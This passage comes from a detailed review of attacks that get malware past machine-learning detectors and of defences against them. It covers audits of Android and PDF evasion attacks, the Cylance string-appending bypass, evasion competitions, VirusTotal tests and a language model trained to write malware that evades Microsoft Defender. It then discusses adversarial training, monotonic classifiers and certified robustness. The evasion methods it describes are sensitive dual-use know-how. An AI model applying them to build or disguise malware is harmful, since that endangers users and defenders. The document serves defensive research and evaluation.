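Few of these researchers ran the files they altered. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none had properly tested whether the malware still worked. Most checked at best that the altered app could be installed or opened. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app could pass either check even if that code had stopped working.

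The auditors then compared the behavior of original and altered apps on a real phone, recording which system functions each app called. Every altered app they examined from a 2020 attack could be installed, but of the 50 they ran, only 20 ran without a fatal error and only 8 behaved like the original. The attack that Pierazzi and colleagues presented with their four constraints produced only four finished apps out of 100 against Drebin, and none of the four ran. After the auditors repaired the attack's code, every app ran, but between a quarter and a third of those they tested still behaved differently from the original. A 2023 attack had a reported success rate of 84% against Drebin within 40 queries, but only 56% of its tested apps kept their behavior, which lowers the estimated success rate to about 48%.

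The audit has weaknesses. Scano and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, they tested 50 apps per method, and their correction assumes that broken apps are as likely to evade the detector as working ones. Old research code also stops working as the software around it changes, so some of the failures may not have occurred in the original experiments. Malware doesn't behave identically every time, either. When Xu and colleagues ran each of their unaltered PDFs ten times, the most common behavior appeared in 95% of the runs on average. However, 46 of 50 apps made by the auditors' own method passed the same test, so it isn't impossibly strict.

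REPLICANT's 78.8% success rate has not been audited in this way, and nobody has measured how many of its altered apps still work. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each added fragment changes the detector's features and scored the attack on those features. They consider the changes safe because the attack only adds code. But the apps that failed the audit had also received code from harmless apps, which sometimes made them crash at startup or kept parts of the original from running. If only 56% of REPLICANT's altered apps worked, its success rate would be 44%.

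### Which files, which year, which detector

A success rate also depends on which files researchers choose to attack. Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept 500. The largest cut came from the sandbox, where only 1,414 files showed the network activity the researchers needed. The second largest came from Hidost, which detected only 502 of the remaining 1,384 files before anyone had altered them and missed the other 64%.

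McFadden and colleagues likewise attacked only malware that every one of their detectors caught. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of unaltered 2021 malware that they hadn't seen in training, 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. If a detector catches 36% of the next year's malware and an attack gets 79% of those files through, the share of missed malware rises from 64% to about 92%. More than two thirds of those misses would happen without any attack, though aging adds only about 28 of the 92 points, because the detector already missed about 36% of malware from its training year. The calculation is rough, because malware that all the detectors recognize isn't a typical sample, but it shows that an attacker facing a neglected detector may hardly need an evasion attack.

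Counting files that the classifier missed before they were altered inflates the success rate. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack programs on a large collection of Windows malware, kept the best result for each file, and reported that 98.35% of the altered files in one group evaded EMBER. But EMBER had detected only 42.1% of the originals, and the group includes files it had missed.

McFadden and colleagues followed guidelines including those in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022). They trained on older apps, tested on newer ones, and kept malware to about a tenth of the total, close to its real share. Many earlier experiments did not meet these guidelines. The 500 PDFs in the 2016 study exploited two flaws from 2007 and 2009, and the sandbox opened them on Windows XP. Biggio and colleagues split their files at random rather than by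 date, so their detectors may have been trained on files newer than the test files.

Attacks can succeed more or less often on newer data. In Scano and colleagues' tests, the 2023 attack evaded Drebin for 84% of apps from 2018 and 31% of apps from 2020 to 2022. The two collections also differ in how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware, so age may not explain the whole drop. McFadden and colleagues kept the detector the same, and their average success rate rose from 70% for malware from the training year to 95% for malware from three years later. Changing only the labeling rule, to require four antivirus products to flag an app instead of two, raised their headline figure from 78.8% to 94.1%.

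Every target so far is a single static model, with no behavioral layer behind it. Laboratory detectors also tolerate more false alarms than products can; the network Grosse and colleagues attacked had a false-alarm rate of 2%. A product needs a higher threshold for flagging a file, so an attacker doesn't have to lower the file's score as much to evade detection. Laboratory evasion rates can therefore understate the weakness of a single model as well as overstate the danger to a whole product.

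### What the falling query counts mean

| Attack | What the attacker had | Queries | Success | Did anyone run the altered files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | The whole model, or the features and 100 verdicts | None per file | Almost always, for a linear model | No |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2016 | The whole model | None | Up to 85% | No |
| Xu and colleagues, 2016 | Scores | At most about 270 or 80 per file, depending on the detector | 100% of 500 files | Yes, in a sandbox |
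| Hu and Tan, 2017 | The features and verdicts | Over a million in training | 98% to 100% | No, there were no files |
| A 2023 attack, retested by Scano and colleagues | Scores | Up to 40 per file | 84% on older apps, 31% on newer ones, against Drebin | Yes, and 56% worked |
| McFadden and colleagues, 2026 | A stand-in detector and verdicts | 7.4 per file on average | 78.8% | No |

Over 13 years, the information an attacker needs about the target has shrunk from the whole model to a handful of yes-or-no answers. This is partly because public collections of labeled apps have grown, so an attacker can train a good substitute model and do most of the search for evasions on it. Hiding the model and its scores therefore protects a vendor less than it once did.

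The fall in queries is harder to interpret because the experiments in the table attack different kinds of file and different detectors. Even a random search with 20 queries evades the 2026 Android detectors more than half the time. Comparisons under the same 20-query limit suggest a smaller gain. The strongest earlier Android attack averaged 9.3 queries per file, and the new policy averaged 7.4.

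In all of these experiments, an attacker loses only computing time when an attempt fails. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator doesn't adapt the detector to the files the attacker submits. If each of REPLICANT's failures used up all 20 queries, its successes took about four queries on average, and the detector flagged about three files before one got through. With the 10% chance of exposure per blocked try from the earlier example, an attacker who is flagged three times has a 27% chance of being caught before succeeding. The 2016 study reproduces the situation of an attacker with a private copy of the detector, who doesn't face this risk.

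The 2016 search needed 5 to 16 minutes per file, mostly to check that the file still worked. Jurečková and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of five Windows attack programs in which the quickest averaged 5.73 seconds per file. Attackers can check their own malware more easily than researchers can, because they know what it should do and have a computer on which it runs. Xu and colleagues made this point about their own selection of files. Broken files like those in the audit would therefore mean some extra attempts for a real attacker, but would rarely stop one who tests their files.

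## Tests against commercial antivirus products and in competitions

Commercial antivirus products are harder to study than laboratory models because their vendors keep the designs secret and can change them at any time. Researchers have found that the share of altered malware that gets past these products ranges from about 2% to 99%. Contests fall between laboratory and commercial tests, because contestants attack other people's detectors under fixed rules.

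### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get most malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance that used a neural network to classify programs. According to Tom's Hardware's *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass*, Skylight's researchers found that the product relied heavily on text strings inside a file and was biased toward a particular video game. They appended selected strings to malicious files and left the programs' own code unchanged.

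Accounts of the success rate differ. Tom's Hardware reported that the method worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for 90% of a set of 384 files, while SecurityWeek put the rate for the larger set at over 83%. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, put it at about 85% and added that Cylance's own tests had found 50%. CERT/CC considered the attacker's effort low at either rate. Laboratory attacks run a new search for each file, but Skylight's researchers analyzed the product once and could then reuse the list on almost any program. That analysis may now take less time. TrustedSec's *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, a security firm's account of its own work, reports that language models cut the analysis of five endpoint products from weeks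 to days.

The weakness came partly from an attempt to limit false alarms. CERT/CC noted that Cylance had made unusual design choices so that the model could whitelist files (clear them as known to be harmless). *MAB-Malware* (2020), the paper behind one of the Windows attacks described earlier, similarly attributes commercial detectors' reliance on simple features to the need to decide quickly and raise few false alarms.

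Skylight withheld some details but published its findings without giving the vendor time to prepare a patch. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal, because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components. It also announced a fix that added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company could update its cloud scoring at once and sent new software to customers' computers soon after.

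It is less clear how much the fix achieved beyond stopping Skylight's list. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight's chief executive said that removing the bias would probably require choosing different features and retraining the model, which is much slower than sending out a new signature. In September 2019, BlackBerry announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* that the testing firm SE Labs had altered common malware using Skylight's techniques and others, and that the updated product had caught every version. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement does not give the number of files. CERT/CC expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough room to evade detection, but it based this largely on image recognition, where attackers do not have to keep a program working.

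### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of model

Kaspersky ran a similar experiment on a neural network that its researchers built to resemble one in its products. They trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and set the threshold for a false positive rate of one in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the 1% common in laboratory work. At that threshold, the network caught about 60% of the malware in a test collection.

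An attack with full access to the network then removed the detection for about 89% of the files, so the network would have caught only about 7% of the collection. The researchers altered lists of features, restricting the changes to imitate what adding material to a real file can do. They also tested an attacker who knows the features but not the model, and who scans files with the product and trains substitute models on its verdicts. This attack did about as well but needed more steps of calculation.

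Kaspersky's researchers looked for one addition that would disguise many files, as Skylight's list had done against Cylance. The best single addition removed only 17% of detections, and a small set of additions for different groups of files removed 25% to 30%. Skylight's list therefore seems to have depended on a peculiarity of Cylance's model. Against Kaspersky's network, an attacker would have to tailor the changes to each file.

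Kaspersky says that fooling this network would not by itself get malware past its products, which also use behavioral detection, data from its cloud and human analysts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### The evasion competition

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition began in 2019 as a joint project of the security company Endgame and MRG Effitas, a firm that tests antivirus products. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* sets out the first year's rules. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and three openly available models, and had to alter each program so that it evaded the models and still worked. A sandbox checked whether the altered programs still worked. Each program earned one point for each model it evaded, so a perfect score was 150.

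| Year | Registered | Detectors | Best attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 70 | Three open models | All 50 files past all three models |
| 2020 | About 60 | Two contestants' entries and an open model | All 50 files past all three |
| 2021 | More than 120 | Six contestants' entries | 25 to 32 files past all six |

MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* describes a 2019 contest in which 11 contestants got a file past at least one model, and two reached 150 points within hours of each other. Some of the winner's changes initially broke the malware. Appending data to a file fooled some of the learned models, but the organizer found that ordinary signature scanning still caught most files changed only in this way. Another common method was to compress a program inside a wrapper, but at least one learned detector flagged even the Windows calculator, a harmless program, after the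 organizer wrapped it.

A defenders' track opened in 2020. Each entry had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds, so the eventual winners chose not to run the files. Attackers saw only yes-or-no verdicts. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defense, which combined several models, signatures, rules for spotting stuffed files and a record of earlier submissions, and flagged a file if any of these did. It let through 23% of the attackers' files, compared with 58% for the other entry and 94% for the open model. These percentages cover only working files that had evaded at least one detector, so they rank the defenses but overstate how often an ordinary attempt succeeded.

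The strongest attackers, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, used 741 queries, or about 15 per file. They hid each malicious program in encoded form inside another program, where static analysis could not read it. An automated search that added harmless content, as many laboratory attacks do, got no malware past the winning defense. Quiring and colleagues concluded that most contestants had relied on expert knowledge of Windows files and had hardly used systematic attacks on the learned model.

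CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that for the last five days of the contest, the scoring system accepted files that crashed. After the organizers corrected the error, the apparent winner lost first place to Ceschin and Botacin.

Defenders did better in 2021, when no contestant achieved a perfect score. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports almost 90,000 malware submissions, of which fewer than 0.2% evaded the best models. But Ceschin and Botacin, who won again, made 196 evasions in 600 checks, or one in three. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 196 include evasions of weaker models. Still, the leading contestants got at least 25 files past all six detectors. The 0.2% is an average over all submissions, and skilled attackers did far better. The leaders had also built some of the detectors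 themselves, which gave them an advantage that outsiders lack.

The 2022 contest dropped malware for face recognition and phishing detection, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022*.

### Many antivirus engines at once

None of the contest's detectors was a commercial product. Researchers usually test altered files against commercial products by submitting them to VirusTotal and counting the engines that still flag them. CUJO AI did this with ten of the 2020 contest files. On average, 79% of engines flagged the originals and 62% flagged the winners' versions. Packing the originals into an ordinary self-extracting archive, which required no machine learning, lowered their average detection rate to 53%.

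Attacks developed against a research model mostly fail when researchers submit the same files to leading products. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) trained a reinforcement-learning attack against EMBER and then submitted the resulting files to eight top-rated products through VirusTotal. It also tested MAB-Malware and a control that chose its changes at random. The table compares these results with those that the developers of two attacks reported for their own work, as Košťál and Jureček summarize them.

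| Attack | Evaded EMBER or similar models | Evaded commercial products | Did the attack work directly against the products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attack, 2023 | 54% | 2.3% on average | No |
| Random changes, 2023 | 37% | 11.7% on average | No |
| MAB-Malware, retested in 2023 | 76% | 2.6% on average | No |
| MAB-Malware, developers' figures | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% | Apparently |
| MalwareTotal, developers' figures | 99% | 93% and 99% (two products) | Apparently |

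Random changes beat the trained attack against all eight products. Anderson and colleagues found something similar in 2018. On one set of files, their trained attack cut the typical number of engines that raised an alarm from 54 out of 65 to 26, while random changes cut it to 16. Training probably taught these attacks quirks of the research model that the products don't share. The last two rows show the opposite result, probably because an attack that gets verdicts from the product itself can adapt to it, as REPLICANT did with its Android targets. The products and years also differ, and developers have an incentive to present their own attacks favorably.

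Košťál and Jureček's 2026 test supports the first pattern. Their altered files easily evaded some of VirusTotal's engines, but most of the ten top-rated products resisted them. Attacks that targeted EMBER transferred worse than the others. All their attack programs also did poorly against a model trained on the newer EMBER2024 data. That model caught 97.6% of one set of original files, while EMBER had missed more than half of them. Research detectors may therefore be weak partly because of their age.

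*A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* found higher evasion rates for Anderson and colleagues' attack, which evaded nine products 19% to 67% of the time, and 44% on average. But many of the evasive files may have been broken. When the other 2023 paper applied that attack's changes one at a time to 100 harmless programs, some kinds of change left as few as 4 of them working. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their files still worked either.

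An average over all engines is also a poor guide to whether a particular victim's antivirus product would catch the malware. In *MalFox* (2020), altering malware cut the average share of engines that flagged it from 68.8% to 29.7%, and the paper argues that this matters because most people install only one or two products. But people do not choose products at random from VirusTotal's list, and the leading products resist evasion better than the average one. *MalGEN* (2025) tested new programs written by language models, with no detected originals for comparison. Between 43% and 48% of them were not flagged by any engine. This result shows how engines handle unfamiliar code, some of which may not be harmful enough to flag.

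### Why product tests are hard to read

Košťál and Jureček warn that vendors may configure their engines differently on VirusTotal than in the products customers run, for instance by leaving out the cloud service that runs a suspicious file and watches its behavior. A file that evades detection on VirusTotal may therefore be caught on a customer's computer. MAB-Malware's developers acknowledged that their method cannot get past behavioral detection.

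Installed antivirus products are also hard to test because they may look up unfamiliar files on the vendor's servers, so their verdicts can change overnight without any update to the computer. Researchers who switch the lookup off get more stable results, but they are testing a weaker product. Some licenses also forbid naming the product. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) therefore tested four antivirus products under code names, which makes the results hard for anyone else to check.

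Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran into several of these problems at once. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells software that automatically attacks customers' networks to find weaknesses. They ran this software against a lab of eight computers protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, to compare AI agents that adjust Defender's settings. They had switched off cloud protection because Microsoft changes it independently of the experiment. Even so, Defender's automatic blocks rose from 111 in a test on May 18 to 991 on May 20, although the lab and settings were the same.

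The researchers attribute the rise to the product's autonomous component, whose behavior changed during the study. Leftover alerts may also have contributed, because Defender treats a computer with many past alerts as high-risk and intervenes more readily. The researchers began clearing this history fully only after the second of their four pairs of experiments. The starting tests of the last two pairs, both run after this change, recorded 2 and 71 blocks. Whatever the cause, two attackers who used the same method a few days apart could have faced very different levels of blocking.

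Defender's logs did not reliably record what it had stopped. It reports some rules at most once an hour for each process, so a log can show one block where there were many. Other entries can be false alarms, as when a rule against password theft fired 55 times, mostly or entirely on ordinary Windows activity. Blocking is also less complete than the number of layers might suggest. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier test of 11 commercial EDR products in which most neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks.

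### A small language model against Microsoft Defender

In 2025 Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank trained a language model by trial and error to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* reports that the model's programs got past Defender completely about 8% of the time, after three months of work and about $1,500 of training. Avery claims in *Training Specialist Models*, the announcement of a conference talk, that a specialist model can clearly outperform the best general ones at this task.

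Avery's comparison supports that claim for the models of the time. Anthropic's model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate below 0.5% for DeepSeek's model, while Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* reports 1.1%. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison may no longer hold. Neither article includes a response from Microsoft, and no one seems to have publicly repeated the test against a later version of Defender.

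The articles do not give the number of programs Avery tested or Defender's settings. They also do not separate programs that Defender caught from programs that didn't run. The difference matters because an attacker can discard a broken program without risk. The $1,500 covers only the computing, and three months of a specialist's time would cost far more.

With those reservations, an 8% rate is low but could still be useful to an attacker. If attempts were independent, as in the simplest version of the repeated-attempts model, an attacker would need 12 or 13 tries on average, compared with 100 at a 1% rate. If each failure also carried a 10% risk of exposure, the chance of getting through before exposure would be about 47% at the 8% rate and 9% at the 1% rate. An attacker can avoid much of that risk by testing on a private copy of the product. Sophos has found a criminal group's partly AI-written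 lab for testing malware against three EDR products.

Malware that evades an antivirus product in a test lab must still reach the victim's computers and evade the product there, where its settings, cloud data and recent history may be different. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that only 12 of the 405 AI-linked malware samples that the security company Palo Alto Networks analyzed had reached computers in real use.

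## Experiments on making detectors harder to evade

Most of the detectors in the attacks described so far had no particular protection against evasion. A detector can be hardened, but it then usually misses more ordinary malware or raises more false alarms. Whether hardening is worth the lost accuracy depends partly on how many attackers try to evade the detector.

### Training on evasive files

In adversarial training, defenders attack their own detector, add the files that got through to the training data with the label "malicious", retrain, and start again. They stop when the attack finds few new evasions. Mathematically, they choose the model parameters φ that minimize the average, over all training files x, of

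max L(f_φ(x′), y), with x′ in Δ(x)

where y is the correct label, L is the penalty for a wrong score, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defenders expect an attacker to make. The maximum stands for the attack, and minimizing it stands for the retraining. The detector learns nothing about changes that the defenders left out of Δ(x).

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested how much the choice of Δ(x) matters. They hardened PDF detectors in two ways. One used the genetic search of Xu and colleagues, which alters real files and checks that they still work. The other used a simulated attack that needs less computation and edits the list of features directly, with a penalty for larger changes. They then ran the genetic search on 100 other malicious PDFs and counted how many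 it failed to disguise.

| Detector | No hardening | Hardened with the simulated attack | Hardened with the genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, an earlier version of Hidost | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| Copy of PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| Copy of PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

Training on the simulated attack worked for PDFRate, which looks at a file's content, but fell well short for the two detectors that look at its structure. Training on the real search worked for every detector that needed it, though for SL2013 the search kept finding many new evasions until about the sixth of ten rounds. However, the detectors in the last column did badly when Tong and colleagues tested them against attack programs of other designs, so their scores partly reflect training on one attack.

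Hardening had little effect on how well most of these detectors ranked ordinary malicious files above benign ones overall. But the versions of Hidost and PDFRate hardened by simulation caught clearly fewer malicious files at false positive rates below about 1%, the range where products have to operate. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that such retraining had also drastically raised false positives in earlier experiments.

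McFadden and colleagues used REPLICANT, their learned Android attacker, to harden seven detectors. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker with full access to the current detector, then added every evasive variant it found during training to the detector's training data. They doubled the attacker's training time every five rounds, because with a fixed training time it ran out of new evasions after about five rounds. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with an older attack that always adds whichever code fragment lowers the detector's score most.

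After hardening with REPLICANT, the detectors let through 9.9% of REPLICANT's files and 16.3% of the older attack's. After hardening with the older attack, they let through 62.4% of REPLICANT's files and 35.6% of the older attack's. One detector, which takes a vote among decision trees, was trained on the older attack and then missed it only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT still evaded that detector 77.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues argue that hardening with REPLICANT works better because the older attack keeps returning to a few code fragments, while a program that is still learning tries many combinations, so the detector sees more of what an attacker could do.

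Hardening lowered the detectors' average F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. In the first month of use, the average fell from 80.4 to 74.8 after hardening with REPLICANT and to 77.3 after hardening with the older attack. One detector's F1 fell by 18 points.

The protection was also narrow. McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the available code fragments, and an attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacker the remaining fragments in steps, its success rate reached 91.3% with the full set. The added fragments, like the original ones, were harmless code copied from other apps, so an attacker may not need a new technique to undo the hardening.

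Jurečková and colleagues compared one round of retraining with repeated rounds. They used MAB-Malware as the attacker and a separate detector for each of three Windows malware families. The table gives the share of malicious files that evaded detection.

| Malware family | No hardening | One round | Three to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
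| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

Repeated rounds clearly beat one round, but the near-perfect last column rests on very little data. Each family had only 500 files, half of them harmless, and the percentages imply about 50 malicious test files per family. Strab's 1.9% is one file in 53, and zero evasions in 50 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also used the same attack program for training and testing. The one Strab file that got through took 3,118 queries, compared with an average of 31 before hardening. If each blocked query carried even a 1% risk of exposure, almost no attacker would last that long, but the query count comes from a single file.

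Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, concludes that the success of adversarial training depends on a combination of factors, including the detector's features, the model's flexibility and how realistic the training attacks are. That may explain why the same training method worked much better on some of Tong and colleagues' detectors than on others.

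### Scores that added content cannot lower

Attackers often evade detection by adding harmless-looking content, because it rarely breaks the program. A monotonic classifier closes off this route. Here is an invented detector that adds up weights and flags any file scoring above 3:

| What the detector sees | Ordinary weight | Monotonic weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites many files | +2 | +2 |
| Downloads and runs another program | +1.5 | +1.5 |
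| Has a help menu | −1 | 0 |
| Contains text from a popular game | −2 | 0 |

A piece of ransomware with the first two features scores 3.5, so both versions flag it. If its author adds text from the game, the ordinary score drops to 1.5 and the file passes. The monotonic score stays at 3.5 whatever the author adds.

The drawback is false alarms on harmless software, such as a backup program that rewrites many files, downloads its own updates and has a help menu. The ordinary detector scores this program 2.5 and allows it. The monotonic detector can't lower the score because of the help menu, so it scores the program 3.5 and raises a false alarm. The defender could avoid this by raising the threshold to 3.5, but the detector would then miss the ransomware too.

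A score f is monotonic if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever every feature in x′ is at least as large as in x. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) pointed out that monotonicity protects a detector only if attackers can't easily lower its features. They therefore cut about 200,000 features of Windows programs to about 100,000 by dropping those that an attacker could easily switch both on and off, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They also redefined some of the others. For example, they replaced the number of files a program opens with whether it opens at least 32. They changed "signed by Microsoft" to "not signed by Microsoft", because anyone can strip a signature from a program but few can obtain one.

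Incer and colleagues trained classifiers on VirusTotal scans from before a given date and tested them on later scans, repeating this for five dates in 2013 and 2014. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier caught 61.9% of the malware on average, and an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6%. The researchers call this gap of about 13 points the cost of security.

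A defender can recover much of that loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file when either one does. With stricter thresholds for each, to keep the combined false positive rate near 1%, the pair caught 73% of the malware. The monotonic classifier caught 56% on its own, and an attacker limited to the easy changes could not hide those files. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so those files could still be modified to evade detection.

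Microsoft added monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018. They run alongside the ordinary models because they detect less malware on their own. The company reported in 2019 that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model blocked, but it gave no false alarm rate with that figure. Microsoft also described criminals who had obtained trusted signatures by impersonating registered businesses, which weakens Incer and colleagues' assumption that attackers cannot get them. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures.

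### When the features are not monotonic

A monotonic score gives no protection if adding content can lower a feature. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) proved that a detector withstands a given set of changes if its score is monotonic and none of the changes can lower any feature. They also proved that any detector that withstands those changes can be rewritten as a monotonic score on suitably processed features. In principle, then, a monotonic detector with the right features could match the accuracy of any equally robust detector.

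Those features are hard to find. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attack programs, for 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious Windows files. A neural network with the usual EMBER features resisted every attack on 82.0% of the files, and a monotonic network with the same features did so on only 71.5%. Some EMBER features are proportions, such as the share of each byte value in the file, so an attacker can lower them by adding other bytes. With 40 hand-picked features that are difficult to reduce, the monotonic network resisted every attack. But its score for ranking malicious files above harmless ones was only 0.69, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

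They then tried to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same, so a detector can safely use the sum. Their system, ERDALT, learned such combinations from 1,033 evasive files. It resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the files, with a ranking score of 0.93. Adversarial training with the same examples resisted about 95% and ranked files slightly better, so the more elaborate ERDALT had no clear advantage here. Both methods depend on the examples covering what attackers will do.

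### A cheaper monotonic detector

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this drawback for Android. Many neural networks add up the contributions of an app's features, which lets harmless additions cancel suspicious evidence. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the largest number at each position across all the app's features. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them. The last step multiplies the maxima by non-negative weights, so adding a feature cannot lower the final score either. MalSets also uses a general-purpose language model to process the text of each feature, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained. In the test data, 85% of the distinct features had never occurred in the training year.

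The researchers attacked MalSets with five programs that could each add up to 100 code fragments per app. They had rewritten one of these, which had full access to the model, to exploit the design. None of the five got a detected app through. On ordinary apps, MalSets reached an F1 of 38.4 over 30 months, 20% lower than the 48.1 reached by the same design without the monotonic step. Among three other monotonic designs, the two that the researchers adapted from older detectors lost 23% and 65% of their F1, and the one that follows Incer and colleagues' method lost 37%.

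Even so, the constraint helps only if evasion is common. Herzog and colleagues also simulated attackers who altered every malicious app, and the altered apps entered the detector's monthly training data. The unconstrained design's F1 then fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attackers kept altering each app until it was also unlikely to be selected for human review. MalSets stayed at 38.4. It therefore scored 9.7 points lower than the unconstrained design when there were no attacks, and 1.7 to 8.1 points higher when every malicious app was altered.

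The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues left out attackers who remove or disguise suspicious code, and they calculated how each fragment would change an app's features without running the altered apps. Attackers can also add activity to try to evade behavioral detectors, and *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint there. Each new line in the log of a program's actions cannot lower its score, so harmless-looking activity cannot hide what came before.

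### Features an attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues call a malware feature "conserved" if an attacker cannot change it in isolation without breaking the malicious function. A PDF that attacks through an embedded script, for instance, needs the objects that hold the script and launch it.

Conserved features don't necessarily distinguish malware from harmless files, since many harmless PDFs contain scripts too. Standard statistical methods for choosing features therefore miss them and instead select traits that merely happen to be common in malicious PDFs, such as a missing author name.

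Tong and colleagues repeated the hardening but did not let the simulated attack change any conserved feature. With this restriction, the hardening worked even for the structure-based detectors, where it had previously fallen short. The resulting detectors also resisted several attack programs that were not used in their training, including one designed to hide the conserved features by writing keywords in a different encoding. Training on a simulation that needed little computation and had a few realistic restrictions thus generalized better than training on one real attack. The evidence comes from PDF files that are more than a decade old, and nobody has shown that conserved features are as easy to identify in Windows or Android programs, which can do the same thing in many more ways.

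### Guarantees against changes of a given size

Randomized smoothing protects against changes of any kind, up to a fixed size. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and goes with the majority. A version for malware deletes bytes at random. With invented numbers, the guarantee works like this:

1. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, and classifies what remains of each copy. It flags the file if at least half of the copies look malicious.
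2. For a certain malicious file, 99% of the copies look malicious.
3. The attacker adds r bytes to the file. The chance that a copy loses all of them is 0.995^r, and such a copy is no different from a copy of the original.
4. At least 0.99 × 0.995^r of the copies therefore still look malicious. This is 50.1% for 136 added bytes and 49.8% for 137.

The detector will therefore still catch this file if an attacker adds up to 136 bytes, wherever they go. In practice, it estimates the majority from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

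Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, proved a bound that also covers deleted and replaced bytes. Their detector, built on MalConv, correctly classified 91% of files with a guarantee against any change of up to 128 bytes. But an attacker can easily add thousands of bytes, so Gimenez and colleagues object that limits on the size of a change are unrealistic for malware. They also say that smoothing significantly lowers accuracy.

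*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* measures the size of a change by the parts of a PDF's object tree that it affects. It trains detectors so that a program can prove their resistance to small changes. On 3,461 malicious PDFs, monotonic classifiers had the most provable protection against insertions. Detectors trained against both insertions and deletions had strong protection against each, and they held up better when attackers could make any change.

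### Keeping up with ordinary change

All these defenses assume that the detector still recognizes the malware in its original form, but it often does not. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) showed that experiments can easily hide this problem by splitting files at random instead of by date, or by using too much malware in the test. They avoided both practices, as McFadden and colleagues later did, and proposed reporting accuracy month by month, along with its average over the whole period.

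Incer and colleagues' data show how a detector degrades when nobody updates it. Their ordinary classifier, trained on scans from before March 22, 2013, caught 68% of the malware in the next scans at a false positive rate of 0.9%. By June 2014 it caught 47%, and its false positive rate had risen to 3.8%. A newly trained classifier caught 77% at a false positive rate of 0.9%. Going 14 months without retraining therefore lowered detection by 30 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from making the classifier monotonic. By then the old monotonic classifier caught 44%, almost as much as the old ordinary one.

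McFadden and colleagues measured detector aging and evasion together on Android malware over three years. Each month, they simulated an analyst labeling the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain, then retrained the detector on them.

| Treatment | Average F1 over three years | Success of an attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
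| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
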